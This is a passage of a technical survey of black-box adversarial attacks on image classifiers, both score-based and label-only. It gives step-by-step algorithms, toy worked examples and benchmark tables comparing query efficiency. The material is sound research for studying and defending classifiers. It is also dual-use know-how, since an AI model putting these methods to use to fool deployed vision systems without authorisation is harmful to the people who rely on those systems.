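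Chen and colleagues also reduce the number of coordinates. They search for a perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarge it to the size of the image, which leaves 3,072 numbers to adjust instead of 268,203. If progress stalls, they continue at 64 × 64 and sample more often from regions that have already changed a lot. In one targeted attack on a photograph of a bagel, the search failed at 32 × 32, but the resulting perturbation showed which regions to concentrate on at the higher resolution.

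Chen et al. (2017), in *ZOO*, report success rates and distortions close to those of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, but with a longer running time. The number of queries remained high, at hundreds of thousands for an ImageNet classifier according to *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018).

### Changing every pixel at once

In the same year, Ilyas and colleagues proposed estimating the gradient from random directions that change all the pixels together. Their method comes from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of optimisers that sample random points around the current one. NES works with the average loss over those points:

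L_σ(x) = E[L(x + σu)]

Here u contains an independent standard Gaussian number for each pixel value, and σ is a small constant. The average is an integral of L(θ) times the probability density of θ = x + σu, and this density is proportional to exp(−‖θ − x‖₂² / 2σ²). Only the density depends on x. Differentiating it multiplies it by (θ − x)/σ², which equals u/σ, so

∇L_σ(x) = E[L(x + σu) · u] / σ

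The attacker can estimate the right-hand side with queries, by trying random directions and weighting each one by the loss it gives. But most of that weight is just the loss at x, which is the same in every direction. On the toy classifier with σ = 0.001, the clean score alone contributes 150u to a single sample, while w has a length of only 2.74. These contributions average out to zero, but only after a great many samples. Querying −u along with u cancels them immediately:

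g = (1/n) Σⱼ [ (L(x + σuⱼ) − L(x − σuⱼ)) / 2σ ] · uⱼ

With n directions, this takes 2n queries. Where the loss is close to linear, the term in square brackets is the inner product of uⱼ with the gradient. If the attacker draws u = (0.5, −1, 1, 0.2) on the toy classifier, the inner product with w is 2.2, so the estimate is 2.2u = (1.1, −2.2, 2.2, 0.44), which has three of the four signs right. On a linear loss, such an estimate cannot point away from the true gradient, because its inner product with the gradient is a square.

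To use the estimate in PGD, the attacker replaces each backward pass with 2n queries and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. If the total number of queries is fixed, using more per step makes each gradient estimate more accurate but allows fewer steps.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) uses the same estimator against software that reads text from scanned pages, and points out that the number of queries per step doesn't depend on image size. However, for a fixed number of queries, the estimate is less accurate on larger images. With n directions and d pixel values, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(n/d), which is only 0.014 for 50 directions on Inception-v3.

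PGD can still succeed with such gradients. Ilyas and colleagues tested targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a cap of a million queries. The median attack took 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to estimate a single gradient by symmetric differences.

### How many signs have to be right?

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry measured how much error in the gradient an attack can tolerate. In one version of the experiment, they ran FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, but kept only a randomly chosen 20% of the gradient's signs and set the others to +1 or −1 at random. The attack still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

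About half of the random signs are correct by chance, so roughly 60% of all the signs were right. The effects of the random signs nearly cancel. If the loss is close to linear, the 20% that weren't random should raise it by a fifth as much as full FGSM would, or about as much as FGSM with a budget of 0.01. The result therefore depends as much on the classifier's weakness at small budgets as on the attack. A network trained to withstand perturbations of 0.01 would probably resist most of these examples.

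The experiment used the true gradient to decide which signs to keep, so it used no queries and doesn't show how many an attacker would need. An NES estimate gets far fewer signs right. If all the gradient's entries were the same size, 50 directions on Inception-v3 would give the correct sign for about 50.5% of the entries. The attack works because it takes many steps, each with new random directions, so the errors tend to cancel while the small correct part adds up.

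### Why NES is hard to beat without prior knowledge

Each pair of queries in NES measures one number, the inner product of the gradient g with a chosen direction. After k pairs, the attacker has a system of equations

Ag = y

where the rows of A are the directions and y holds the measurements. Since k is much smaller than d, infinitely many gradients fit. The least-squares method chooses the shortest. If the attacker has measured only the first two pixels of the toy classifier, any vector of the form (2, −1, a, b) fits, and the shortest is (2, −1, 0, 0).

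Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry prove that NES is nearly the same as this method. This method's estimate is the shortest solution, Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y, while the NES estimate is a multiple of Aᵀy. Random directions in 268,203 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.002, so AAᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity and the two estimates point in almost the same direction.

Their theorem bounds the difference between the two estimates' inner products with g. With probability at least 1 − p, the difference is at most of order √((k/d) · log³(k/p)) · ‖g‖₂², which vanishes as d grows. But the constants are large. For 50 directions on Inception-v3 and p = 0.1, the exact bound is 2.8‖g‖₂², even though the difference can never exceed ‖g‖₂². At realistic sizes, the fact that the directions are almost perpendicular is better evidence of a small difference than the bound is.

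Least squares is the best estimator for an attacker who knows nothing else about the gradient g. The measurements contain no information about the part of g that is perpendicular to every direction tried. A guess about that part is as likely to be wrong as right, so on average it only adds error. Formally, of all estimators that fit the measurements exactly, the shortest solution has the smallest variance.

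### Using what the attacker already knows

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry identify two regularities in real gradients that an attacker can use. The first is that the gradient changes slowly during an attack. Along the path of an NES attack on ImageNet images, gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. NES doesn't use this information because it estimates the gradient from scratch at every step.

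Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry averaged the gradient over square tiles and found that the result still pointed in a similar direction to the original. With tiles of 5 × 5 pixels, an attacker on Inception-v3 has to estimate about 10,800 values instead of 268,203. ZOO had earlier relied on the same similarity between neighbouring pixels, without measuring it, when it enlarged a 32 × 32 perturbation to fit the image.

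Their attack is named after bandit problems, in which a player learns only the payoff of the action they choose. It keeps a running guess v of the gradient and repeats four operations:

1. Draw a random direction u.
2. Query two images, one a short distance from the current image along v plus a little of u, and the other the same distance along v minus a little of u.
3. Shift v towards u if the first image has the higher loss and away from u if the second does, by an amount proportional to the difference.
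4. Move the image a small step in the direction of v, and keep v for the next round.

The attacker updates the image after every two queries and keeps information from earlier queries in v. To use the second regularity, the attacker stores v at a lower resolution and enlarges it before each query.

The table gives results for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a cap of 10,000 queries. All three attacks had the same budget under each norm. The averages include only successful attacks.

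| Attack | ℓ∞: failures | ℓ∞: average queries | ℓ2: failures | ℓ2: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits, gradient carried over | 11.6% | 1,781 | 30.4% | 2,690 |
| Bandits, carried over and tiled | 4.6% | 1,117 | 15.5% | 1,858 |

Under ℓ∞, carrying the gradient over lets the attack succeed on harder images, which take more queries, so the average query count over all successful attacks does not fall. On the images where NES also succeeds, it lowered the average from 1,735 queries to 1,214, and adding tiling lowered it to 703. The paper describes the full attack as failing six times less often than NES under ℓ∞, but its figures give a factor of 4.8.

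### Searching the corners of the budget

Under ℓ∞, the best perturbation against a linear model moves every pixel by exactly ε, so an attacker can search for the right signs without computing derivatives. Such perturbations are the corners of the ℓ∞ budget, and SignHunter, by Abdullah Al-Dujaili and Una-May O'Reilly, searches them. As Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) describe in *Square Attack*, SignHunter flips the signs in large blocks of the image, keeps the flips that help, and then repeats with smaller blocks.

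On the toy classifier with ε = 8/255, this search could start by raising all four pixels, which leaves the score at 0.150. Lowering all four instead doesn't help. Lowering only the first two reduces the score to 0.087, so the attacker keeps that change, but lowering the last two as well would undo the gain. The attacker then tests the pixels one at a time and finds that the second should go back up and the third should go down, and the seventh query changes the label. With four pixels this is slower than finite differences, but on a large image, flipping whole blocks can succeed long before the attacker could test every pixel.

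Most values in strong perturbations do lie at the limit. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 ℓ∞ adversarial examples made by AutoAttack and found that 70% of the changes were exactly ±ε. Searching only the corners can still miss an adversarial example. In the version of the toy classifier with an extra unit, no corner of the 10/255 budget changes the label, but leaving the second pixel unchanged and moving the other three does.

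### Square Attack

Square Attack also searches the corners, but it chooses the region to change at random. The ℓ∞ version works as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, change each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose a sign at random and set the change throughout the square to ε with that sign.
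3. Clip to valid pixel values and query the victim.
4. Keep the new square if the margin loss (the true class's score minus the highest other score) has fallen. Otherwise restore the previous image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out.

This is random search, a method from the 1960s. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, starting at 5% of the image's area. With 10,000 queries available, the area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. On Inception-v3, with images 299 pixels wide, the square's side shrinks from 67 pixels to 4.

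Square Attack uses only two of the victim's scores, and only to check whether their difference fell. In an untargeted attack, the true class ranks first until the attack succeeds, so these are always the top two scores. The attack can therefore run unchanged against a service that returns only those two.

Square perturbations suit convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small filters over the image. A filter can respond most strongly when the changed region covers it completely. A 3 × 3 filter fits inside a 6 × 6 square in 16 positions, inside a 4 × 9 rectangle of the same area in 14, and inside a 2 × 18 strip in none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that squares maximise this count, but their proof covers only the first layer.

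They also tested each part of the design on an undefended ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, with ε = 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries. Every version of the attack succeeded on every image, so the versions differed only in how many queries they used.

| Region changed | Signs within the region | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
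| Scattered pixels | One per colour channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Changing a connected region matters most, and the region's exact shape matters less. Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that random search converges to a point where the gradient is zero. Their proof assumes a smooth loss and no projection, and it covers only the version with independent signs, which needed twice as many queries.

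Under ℓ2 the pixels share one budget, so a larger change in one region requires a smaller change in another. The ℓ2 version picks two windows, removes the perturbation from one and uses the freed budget in the other.

The next table compares untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a cap of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the failure rate, followed by the average and median number of queries for successful attacks.

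| Attack and budget | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, ℓ∞ 0.05 | 3.4%; 957; 218 | 1.4%; 727; 136 | 2.0%; 394; 36 |
| SignHunter, ℓ∞ 0.05 | 1.0%; 471; 95 | 0.1%; 129; 39 | 0.3%; 95; 43 |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ 0.05 | 0.3%; 197; 24 | 0.0%; 73; 11 | 0.0%; 31; 1 |
| Bandits, ℓ2 5 | 9.8%; 1,486; 660 | 6.8%; 939; 392 | 10.2%; 511; 196 |
| Square Attack, ℓ2 5 | 7.1%; 1,100; 385 | 0.7%; 616; 170 | 0.8%; 377; 109 |

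The median of 1 query on VGG-16-BN means that the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. The stripes are random and don't depend on the image or the victim, so this result reflects how fragile the network is at ε = 0.05 more than how good the search is.

SimBA is a simpler attack that adds or subtracts one direction at a time. Under ℓ2 on Inception-v3, it averaged 647 queries on the images that Bandits, SimBA and Square Attack could all fool, while Square Attack averaged 352. SimBA appears to beat Square Attack when each attack is averaged over all its successes, but SimBA's average of 651 queries leaves out the 35.5% of images on which it failed.

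Square Attack uses almost the whole budget from the first query, so it doesn't produce small perturbations. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compares it with a general-purpose optimiser that uses only function values. Square Attack succeeded more often on ImageNet, but the optimiser's perturbations were smaller.

### Learning which directions to try

Tiling describes gradients only crudely, and an attacker can learn a better description from another model. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that the gradient of any loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. With 1,000 classes, the gradient at a given image therefore lies in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions, even though an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. On the toy classifier, the gradient is always a multiple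 of w, so an attacker who knew the line along w would need only two queries to find out which way to move along it.

The attacker doesn't know this space, and it changes from image to image. Liu, Shi and colleagues approximate it with a public reference model. They compute the model's gradients on 9,000 images and emphasise the parts that matter most to its predictions. They then use the results to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. During the attack they draw random vectors in the compressed space and decode them into directions to query.

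They added this to the bandit attack and capped it at 10,000 queries per image. Against a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species, the median ℓ2 length of the perturbation fell from 11.18 to 2.73, and accuracy at ε = 2 fell from 94% to 68%. Against an ImageNet classifier, the median fell from 10.55 to 4.00, and accuracy at ε = 2 fell from 98% to 84%.

The gain may partly reflect a weak baseline. A median of 10.55 means the ordinary bandit attack failed on more than half of the ImageNet images at ε = 5, whereas it failed on at most about 10% in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests. The victim models were different, but the gap is large. Liu, Shi and colleagues also didn't compare their score-based attack with Square Attack.

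The theory doesn't fully explain the result either. Liu, Shi and colleagues support the theory by treating each perturbation as a matrix and showing that a few of its components can nearly rebuild it. Using just the top 20% of components raised the median length of Carlini-Wagner perturbations only from 2.27 to 2.44. But a perturbation can be simple as a matrix without lying in the span of the logit gradients, and vice versa. Neither property guarantees that one small set of directions will work for many images and models, so the evidence for that comes from the attack's results.

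GreedyPixel, the attack by Wang and colleagues, also uses another model, but only to decide which pixels to try first. For each pixel, it tests all eight combinations of +ε and −ε in the three colour channels and keeps the best. One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries, and a pass over a 224 × 224 image would take about 400,000. The loss can never rise, but the search can still stop when changing several pixels at once would lower it further, because it changes only one at a time.

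### The strongest attacks in 2026

Recent attacks that don't use another model improve moderately on Square Attack. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) presents RIBA, which saves queries by doing more computation between them. RIBA trains a small network with six hidden units to predict the victim's margin from the perturbation. It then backpropagates through this network to improve the distribution from which it draws its next perturbation. After each query, RIBA updates the network 40 times and the distribution 120 times, all on the attacker's own computer.

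Superpixel Attack, by Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025), perturbs an image in superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It starts by adding ε to every pixel, then flips the sign of the perturbation for one superpixel at a time in one colour channel, keeping each flip unless the loss falls. After trying every superpixel, it divides the image into about four times as many superpixels.

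The table compares both with Square Attack under ℓ∞. The "robust" ResNet-50 is one that Hadi Salman and colleagues trained to resist attacks.

| Attack | Victim | ε | Query cap | Result | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIBA | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10,000 | 100% success, median 50 queries | 100% success, median 67 queries |
| Superpixel | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4/255 | 100 | 47.5% misclassified | 47.6% misclassified |
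| Superpixel | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4/255 | 1,000 | 87.3% misclassified | 84.6% misclassified |
| Superpixel | Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4/255 | 1,000 | 50.2% misclassified | 46.7% misclassified |

Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA on the same ResNet-18 but ran Square Attack with its suggested settings, which gives RIBA an advantage in that row. They also tested both attacks on ViT-B/16, a transformer, using ImageNet at ε = 0.05 and the same cap of 10,000 queries. RIBA's median was 22.5% lower than Square Attack's, but its average was slightly worse. Square Attack's stripes work less well on transformers, which may explain part of RIBA's lower median.

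In Oe and colleagues' tests on 19 ImageNet models, most of them trained to resist attacks, Superpixel Attack beat the best earlier method by an average of 1.65 percentage points with 100 queries and 2.10 with 1,000. SignHunter did better on the undefended ResNet-50 at 100 queries, with 50.1% of images misclassified. These percentages include images that the victim got wrong before the attack, which makes every attack look stronger but doesn't affect the differences between them.

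These results don't identify a single best attack, because the victim models, perturbation budgets and query caps differ. Kaleel Mahmood, Rigel Mahmood and colleagues found in *Back in Black* (2021) that papers on new black-box attacks often left out comparisons with other leading methods. The leading score-based attack is different under ℓ0, where *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) ranks first BruSLe, which uses Bayesian methods to learn which pixels to change. The same paper notes that the strongest score-based attacks can succeed with a few dozen queries, while attacks that use only the label need thousands.

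## What can an attacker do with only the predicted label?

A small change to an image usually changes a classifier's scores slightly but not its label. A score-based attacker can recover every weight of the toy classifier from five queries. All five return the same label, so an attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from them.

Labels become informative at the decision boundary, where a tiny change to the image can flip them. Most label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the victim already misclassifies, however different it looks from x, and move it towards x to shrink δ, keeping the label wrong at every stage. For an untargeted attack, random noise usually works as the starting image. For a targeted attack, the attacker can start from a photograph of the target class.

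A binary search finds the first boundary point. The attacker queries the midpoint between x and the misclassified image, keeps the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images. On the toy classifier, suppose the attacker starts from (0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9), which scores −0.7. The boundary lies 18% of the way from x to that image, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.109 from x. The nearest boundary point is 0.055 from x, so the attacker has to find a better direction.

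### Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues looks for a better direction by a random walk. Each round works as follows.

1. Draw a random change, scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from x, and adjust it so that the distance stays the same.
2. Query the resulting image. If the label is correct, discard the change and draw another.
3. Otherwise, move the image slightly towards x and query again. Keep this move if the label is still wrong.

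A smooth boundary is nearly flat up close, so a small random step sideways along it keeps the wrong label about half the time. The attack therefore takes smaller steps when far fewer than half succeed and larger ones when half or more do. It adjusts the size of its move towards x in a similar way and stops when that move is close to zero.

Boundary Attack's final perturbations are short. On ResNet-50, its median untargeted perturbation was about a third shorter than the Carlini-Wagner attack's and 15% longer than DeepFool's. The Carlini-Wagner attack's default settings probably explain part of the first difference, since DeepFool beat it by even more. Boundary Attack's perturbations were 28% longer than the Carlini-Wagner attack's on MNIST and 32% longer in a targeted test on VGG-19, another ImageNet network.

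Boundary Attack needs many queries to find a very small perturbation. On ResNet-50 it used 1.2 million forward passes per image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack used 16,000 forward passes and as many backward ones. An attacker who only wants a perturbation that people won't notice can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards a photograph of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, the image clearly showed a cat, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

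Defensive distillation has little effect on this attack, which doesn't use the probabilities. The attack's perturbations were 8% larger on a distilled MNIST network than on an ordinary one, and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10.

### HopSkipJump

Boundary Attack discards random steps that fail, although failed steps also give information about where the boundary lies. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both successful and failed steps to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Round t of the attack has three stages.

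1. **Binary search.** Search between the current image and x for a point xₜ that is just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
2. **Estimation of the normal.** Draw B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1 and query the point xₜ + r·u_b for each, where r is a very small radius. Let φ_b be +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct, and compute

   v = (1/B) Σ_b φ_b u_b

3. **Step.** Move from xₜ in the direction of v by ‖xₜ − x‖₂ / √t. If this image gets the correct label, halve the step until the label is wrong.

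The formula in step 2 keeps each direction that leads to a wrong label and reverses each one that leads to the correct label, so every term points to the misclassified side of the boundary. The components parallel to the boundary tend to cancel in the average, which leaves the direction normal to the boundary.

On the toy classifier, the attacker could start from a boundary point and raise one pixel at a time. Raising the first or third pixel gives the correct label, and raising the second or fourth gives the wrong one, so the four terms add up to (−1, 1, −1, 1). The attacker needs only these four labels to find the signs of the best ℓ∞ perturbation. With enough random directions, the attacker can also recover the relative sizes of the weights. With an exact normal, the attack reduces the toy example's distance from 0.109 to 0.063 in the first round and to 0.057 in the second.

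A binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so most of the nearby points may get the same label. The full attack corrects for this by subtracting the average answer φ̄:

v = (1/(B − 1)) Σ_b (φ_b − φ̄) u_b

The attack starts with 100 directions and increases the number in proportion to √t. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the expected direction of v approaches the true normal as r shrinks, if xₜ is on the boundary. The ℓ∞ version of the attack moves along the signs of v.

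*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) approximates the cosine between the estimate and the true normal as √(2n/πd) for n directions and d pixel values, when n is much smaller than d. That is 80% of the cosine that NES gets from the same number of directions, and NES uses two queries per direction instead of one. So a label right at the boundary is about as useful as a score. However, the attacker has to keep returning to the boundary, and each binary search takes about 26 queries on a 224 × 224 colour image.

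The table gives the median perturbation size after a fixed number of queries, first for Boundary Attack and then for HopSkipJump. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images in ten classes.

| Victim and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, untargeted, ℓ2 | 2.78; 0.56 | 2.34; 0.21 | 0.27; 0.13 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, untargeted, ℓ2 | 36.86; 9.75 | 31.95; 2.30 | 2.71; 0.84 |
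| ResNet-50, ImageNet, targeted, ℓ2 | 87.49; 71.99 | 82.91; 38.79 | 40.92; 10.95 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, untargeted, ℓ∞ | 0.262; 0.057 | 0.234; 0.017 | 0.030; 0.007 |

HopSkipJump is ahead in every comparison, and its lead is largest at 5,000 queries, when Boundary Attack has made little progress. Targeted attacks on ImageNet remain difficult. Even after 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 perturbation was 10.95, about twice the budget of 5 that score-based attacks on ImageNet often use.

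### Turning labels into a score

Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute for the missing score. Their label-only attack adds small random noise to the current image many times and measures how often the victim still returns the target class. If the victim returns a ranked list of labels, the attack also uses the target class's position in the list.

On the toy classifier, noise of up to 0.01 per pixel can move the score by at most 0.05. At a score of 0.05 or more, every noisy copy gets the correct label. At 0, half of the copies get the wrong label, and below −0.05 they all do. The share of wrong labels therefore rises smoothly as the score falls through this band, and the attacker can estimate the share's gradient as if it were a score. Outside the band the share is constant, so this method also has to stay near the boundary. It starts from an image of the target class, then alternates between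 tightening the ℓ∞ limit around x for as long as the target class remains the predicted label and changing the image to make that label more stable under noise.

Estimating each NES gradient this way takes 2,500 queries, because the attack uses 50 substitute scores per gradient and 50 noisy copies of the image per score. On Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the attack made the model predict a randomly chosen target class for 90 of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

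### RayS searches over signs

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches only over directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, as SignHunter does with scores. The attacker looks for the direction along which the image reaches the boundary at the smallest radius.

RayS starts with a search direction whose signs are all positive. It then flips the signs in blocks, first the whole image, then halves, then quarters and so on. After each flip, it queries the new direction at the best radius found so far. If the label is correct, the attack treats the boundary as farther away in this direction and rejects the flip after a single query. If the label is wrong, a binary search finds the smaller radius.

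The table follows RayS on the toy classifier, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

| Signs flipped | Direction tried | Radius at the boundary | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Never reaches it | Start |
| All | (−1, −1, −1, −1) | Never reaches it | No |
| First two | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 0.075 | Yes |
| Last two | (−1, −1, −1, −1) | Never reaches it | No |
| First | (1, −1, 1, 1) | Never reaches it | No |
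| Second | (−1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.0375 | Yes |
| Third | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | 0.03 | Yes |
| Fourth | (−1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.075 | No |

A uniform change to all four pixels never reaches the boundary because the weights add up to zero. The final radius of 0.03 is the smallest possible under ℓ∞. On a deep network the guarantee is weaker. With enough queries, RayS ends at a direction that no single flip can improve, but flipping several signs together might.

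Chen and Gu compared RayS with HopSkipJump on 1,000 images per dataset, with a cap of 10,000 queries. The query counts are medians over the successful attacks.

| Victim | ε (ℓ∞) | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 0.3 | 91.2%; 154 queries | 100%; 47 queries |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 99.7%; 714 queries | 99.8%; 344 queries |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.05 | 19.9%; 183 queries | 99.8%; 296 queries |
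| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.05 | 23.7%; 362 queries | 98.9%; 370 queries |

HopSkipJump's lower median on ResNet-50 is misleading because it covers only the fifth of the images on which the attack succeeded, presumably the easiest ones, while RayS's median covers nearly all of them.

### Comparing directions without finding the boundary

RayS runs a full binary search every time it accepts a flip. *ADBA* (2024) avoids this by comparing two directions at a radius where only one of them fools the victim, which is enough to show which is better. On the toy classifier, (−1, 1, 1, 1) reaches the boundary at 0.0375 and (−1, 1, −1, 1) at 0.03. One query for each at a radius of 0.035 shows that the second is better without locating either boundary. ADBA tests two flips at a time. If both fool the victim at the current radius, it reduces the radius until one of them fails. A refined version, ADBA-md,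 uses the typical distribution of boundary distances to choose the next radius.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (January 2026) introduced DPAttack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. It keeps ADBA's pairwise comparisons but changes the starting direction and the blocks. Their theory is that sign flipping works because it gradually recovers the signs of the gradient and so approaches the FGSM perturbation.

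The first theorem is about drawing sign vectors at random until one points roughly along the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image, it requires about 15 trillion draws for an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient. This bound is loose, and a normal approximation gives about 47 million, but either number is impractical. RayS doesn't draw directions at random. The second theorem covers its block search and gives a lower bound on how well the final signs agree with the gradient's. The bound falls each time the search keeps a block that isn't the best one, and the theorem doesn't limit how large these errors can be. It explains how a label-only search can approach FGSM, but doesn't guarantee that it will on a particular victim.

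DPAttack's new starting direction has more practical value. Without querying the model, DPAttack splits the clean image into small blocks, measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies from block to block, generates random noise with the same profile, and keeps only the signs. On ResNet-50, the average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary was 0.078 along this direction, compared with 0.315 along uniform random noise, 0.354 along ADBA's starting direction and 0.518 along RayS's.

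Liu, Zhang and colleagues justify this choice on the grounds that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in clean images, but their measurements only partly support this. On ResNet-50, the correlation was above 0.9 for the two colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness, the channel networks are most sensitive to. A starting pattern of random coloured squares also reached the boundary at 0.091, so much of the gain may come from using blocky patterns of any kind.

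DPAttack then flips whole runs of pixels that share a sign in the starting pattern. RayS and ADBA instead cut the image into equal pieces, which can split such a run or join pixels that need opposite signs. Grouping by runs also shortens the search, because with 8 × 8 pixel blocks an ImageNet image has about 11,000 runs instead of 150,000 separate values.

The next table gives success rates on 200 ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the victim and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. One version of DPAttack uses a fixed block size, and the other makes about 15 queries to choose a size for each image.

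| Query cap | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed | DPAttack, chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 20.5% | 0% |
| 20 | 6.5% | 2% | 3.5% | 37% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 6% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 51.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 49.5% | 62% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On this victim, DPAttack's advantage is almost entirely at small query limits. With 5,000 queries, all three sign-searching attacks fool the victim on every image, with medians of 39 queries for the per-image version of DPAttack, 102 for ADBA and 263 for RayS. The fixed version's results are also somewhat favorable because Liu, Zhang and colleagues picked the block size with the highest average success rate. The fixed version's 20.5% success within five queries depends mainly on the starting pattern, since five labels allow little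 searching.

Every attack in the table succeeds much less often against a network trained to resist attacks. On one such ImageNet network, with a cap of 1,000 queries, the two versions of DPAttack succeeded on 50.5% and 48.5% of images, compared with 45% for ADBA and 44.5% for RayS. On a similar CIFAR-10 network, all four success rates were between 20% and 22.5%.

### Distance and success rate can disagree

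The ranking of attacks in the last table depends on the query cap. HopSkipJump is ahead of RayS and ADBA at 20 queries and far behind them at 50. The ranking can also depend on whether a study reports perturbation size after a fixed number of queries or success rate at a fixed ε.

Suppose one attack finds perturbations of size 0.04 on all four test images, and another finds 0.01, 0.01, 0.06 and 0.06. The second has the smaller average, 0.035. But at ε = 0.05, the first attack succeeds on every image and the second on only half. Shrinking a perturbation that already fits the budget lowers the average distance but doesn't change the success rate.

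Victims can also rank differently by average distance to the boundary than by accuracy at a fixed budget. Chen and Gu ran HopSkipJump on two defended CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with Mądry and colleagues' method and the other with TRADES. The average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary was 0.060 for the first and 0.064 for the second, so the TRADES network looked slightly more robust. But at ε = 0.031, the first network kept 76.8% accuracy and the TRADES network kept 71.6%.

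These differences don't fully explain HopSkipJump's results. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's median perturbation of 0.017 on ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries implies that more than half of their attacks would have succeeded at ε = 0.05, but the two later studies report success rates of about 20% on the same architecture. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' tests, HopSkipJump hardly improved after the first few hundred queries, as if it had become stuck. The studies used different images and possibly different settings, and neither later study explains the gap. The 20% figure is therefore a doubtful measure of what HopSkipJump can do on ImageNet, though RayS's advantage on CIFAR-10 and MNIST doesn't depend on it.

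Counting queries also treats them all as equal, but *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) points out that some may cost an attacker more than others.

### When the labels are noisy

All these attacks assume that the victim always returns the same label for the same image. Some victims don't, because their owners add randomness as a defence or because the labels come from several models or from people. Brendel and colleagues expected label-only attacks to work well despite randomness, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that a small amount makes them fail.

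In their test on MNIST, the victim replaced a small share of its labels with random wrong ones. The table gives the median ℓ2 size of the perturbation, divided by the square root of the number of pixels. PopSkipJump is their version of HopSkipJump for noisy victims. In the last column, HopSkipJump makes each query three times and takes the majority label.

| Labels replaced | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, three votes |
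|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.013 |

Wrong answers do the most damage to the binary search, because a single one sends it into the wrong half of the line and it can't recover. On MNIST, HopSkipJump's search takes about 15 queries, so if each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, more than half of the searches will contain an error. The estimate of the normal is much less sensitive to errors because it averages many answers. By Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula, inverting 5% of the answers means the attacker needs only 23% more directions for the same accuracy.

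PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a statistical one. It assumes that the probability of the correct label follows an S-shaped curve along the line, with an unknown centre, steepness and noise level. After each answer, it updates its estimates of all three and queries the point that should reduce uncertainty most. It stops when further searching would use more queries than it would save later. It then uses the estimated noise level to calculate how many random directions it needs to match HopSkipJump's accuracy on a victim without noise.

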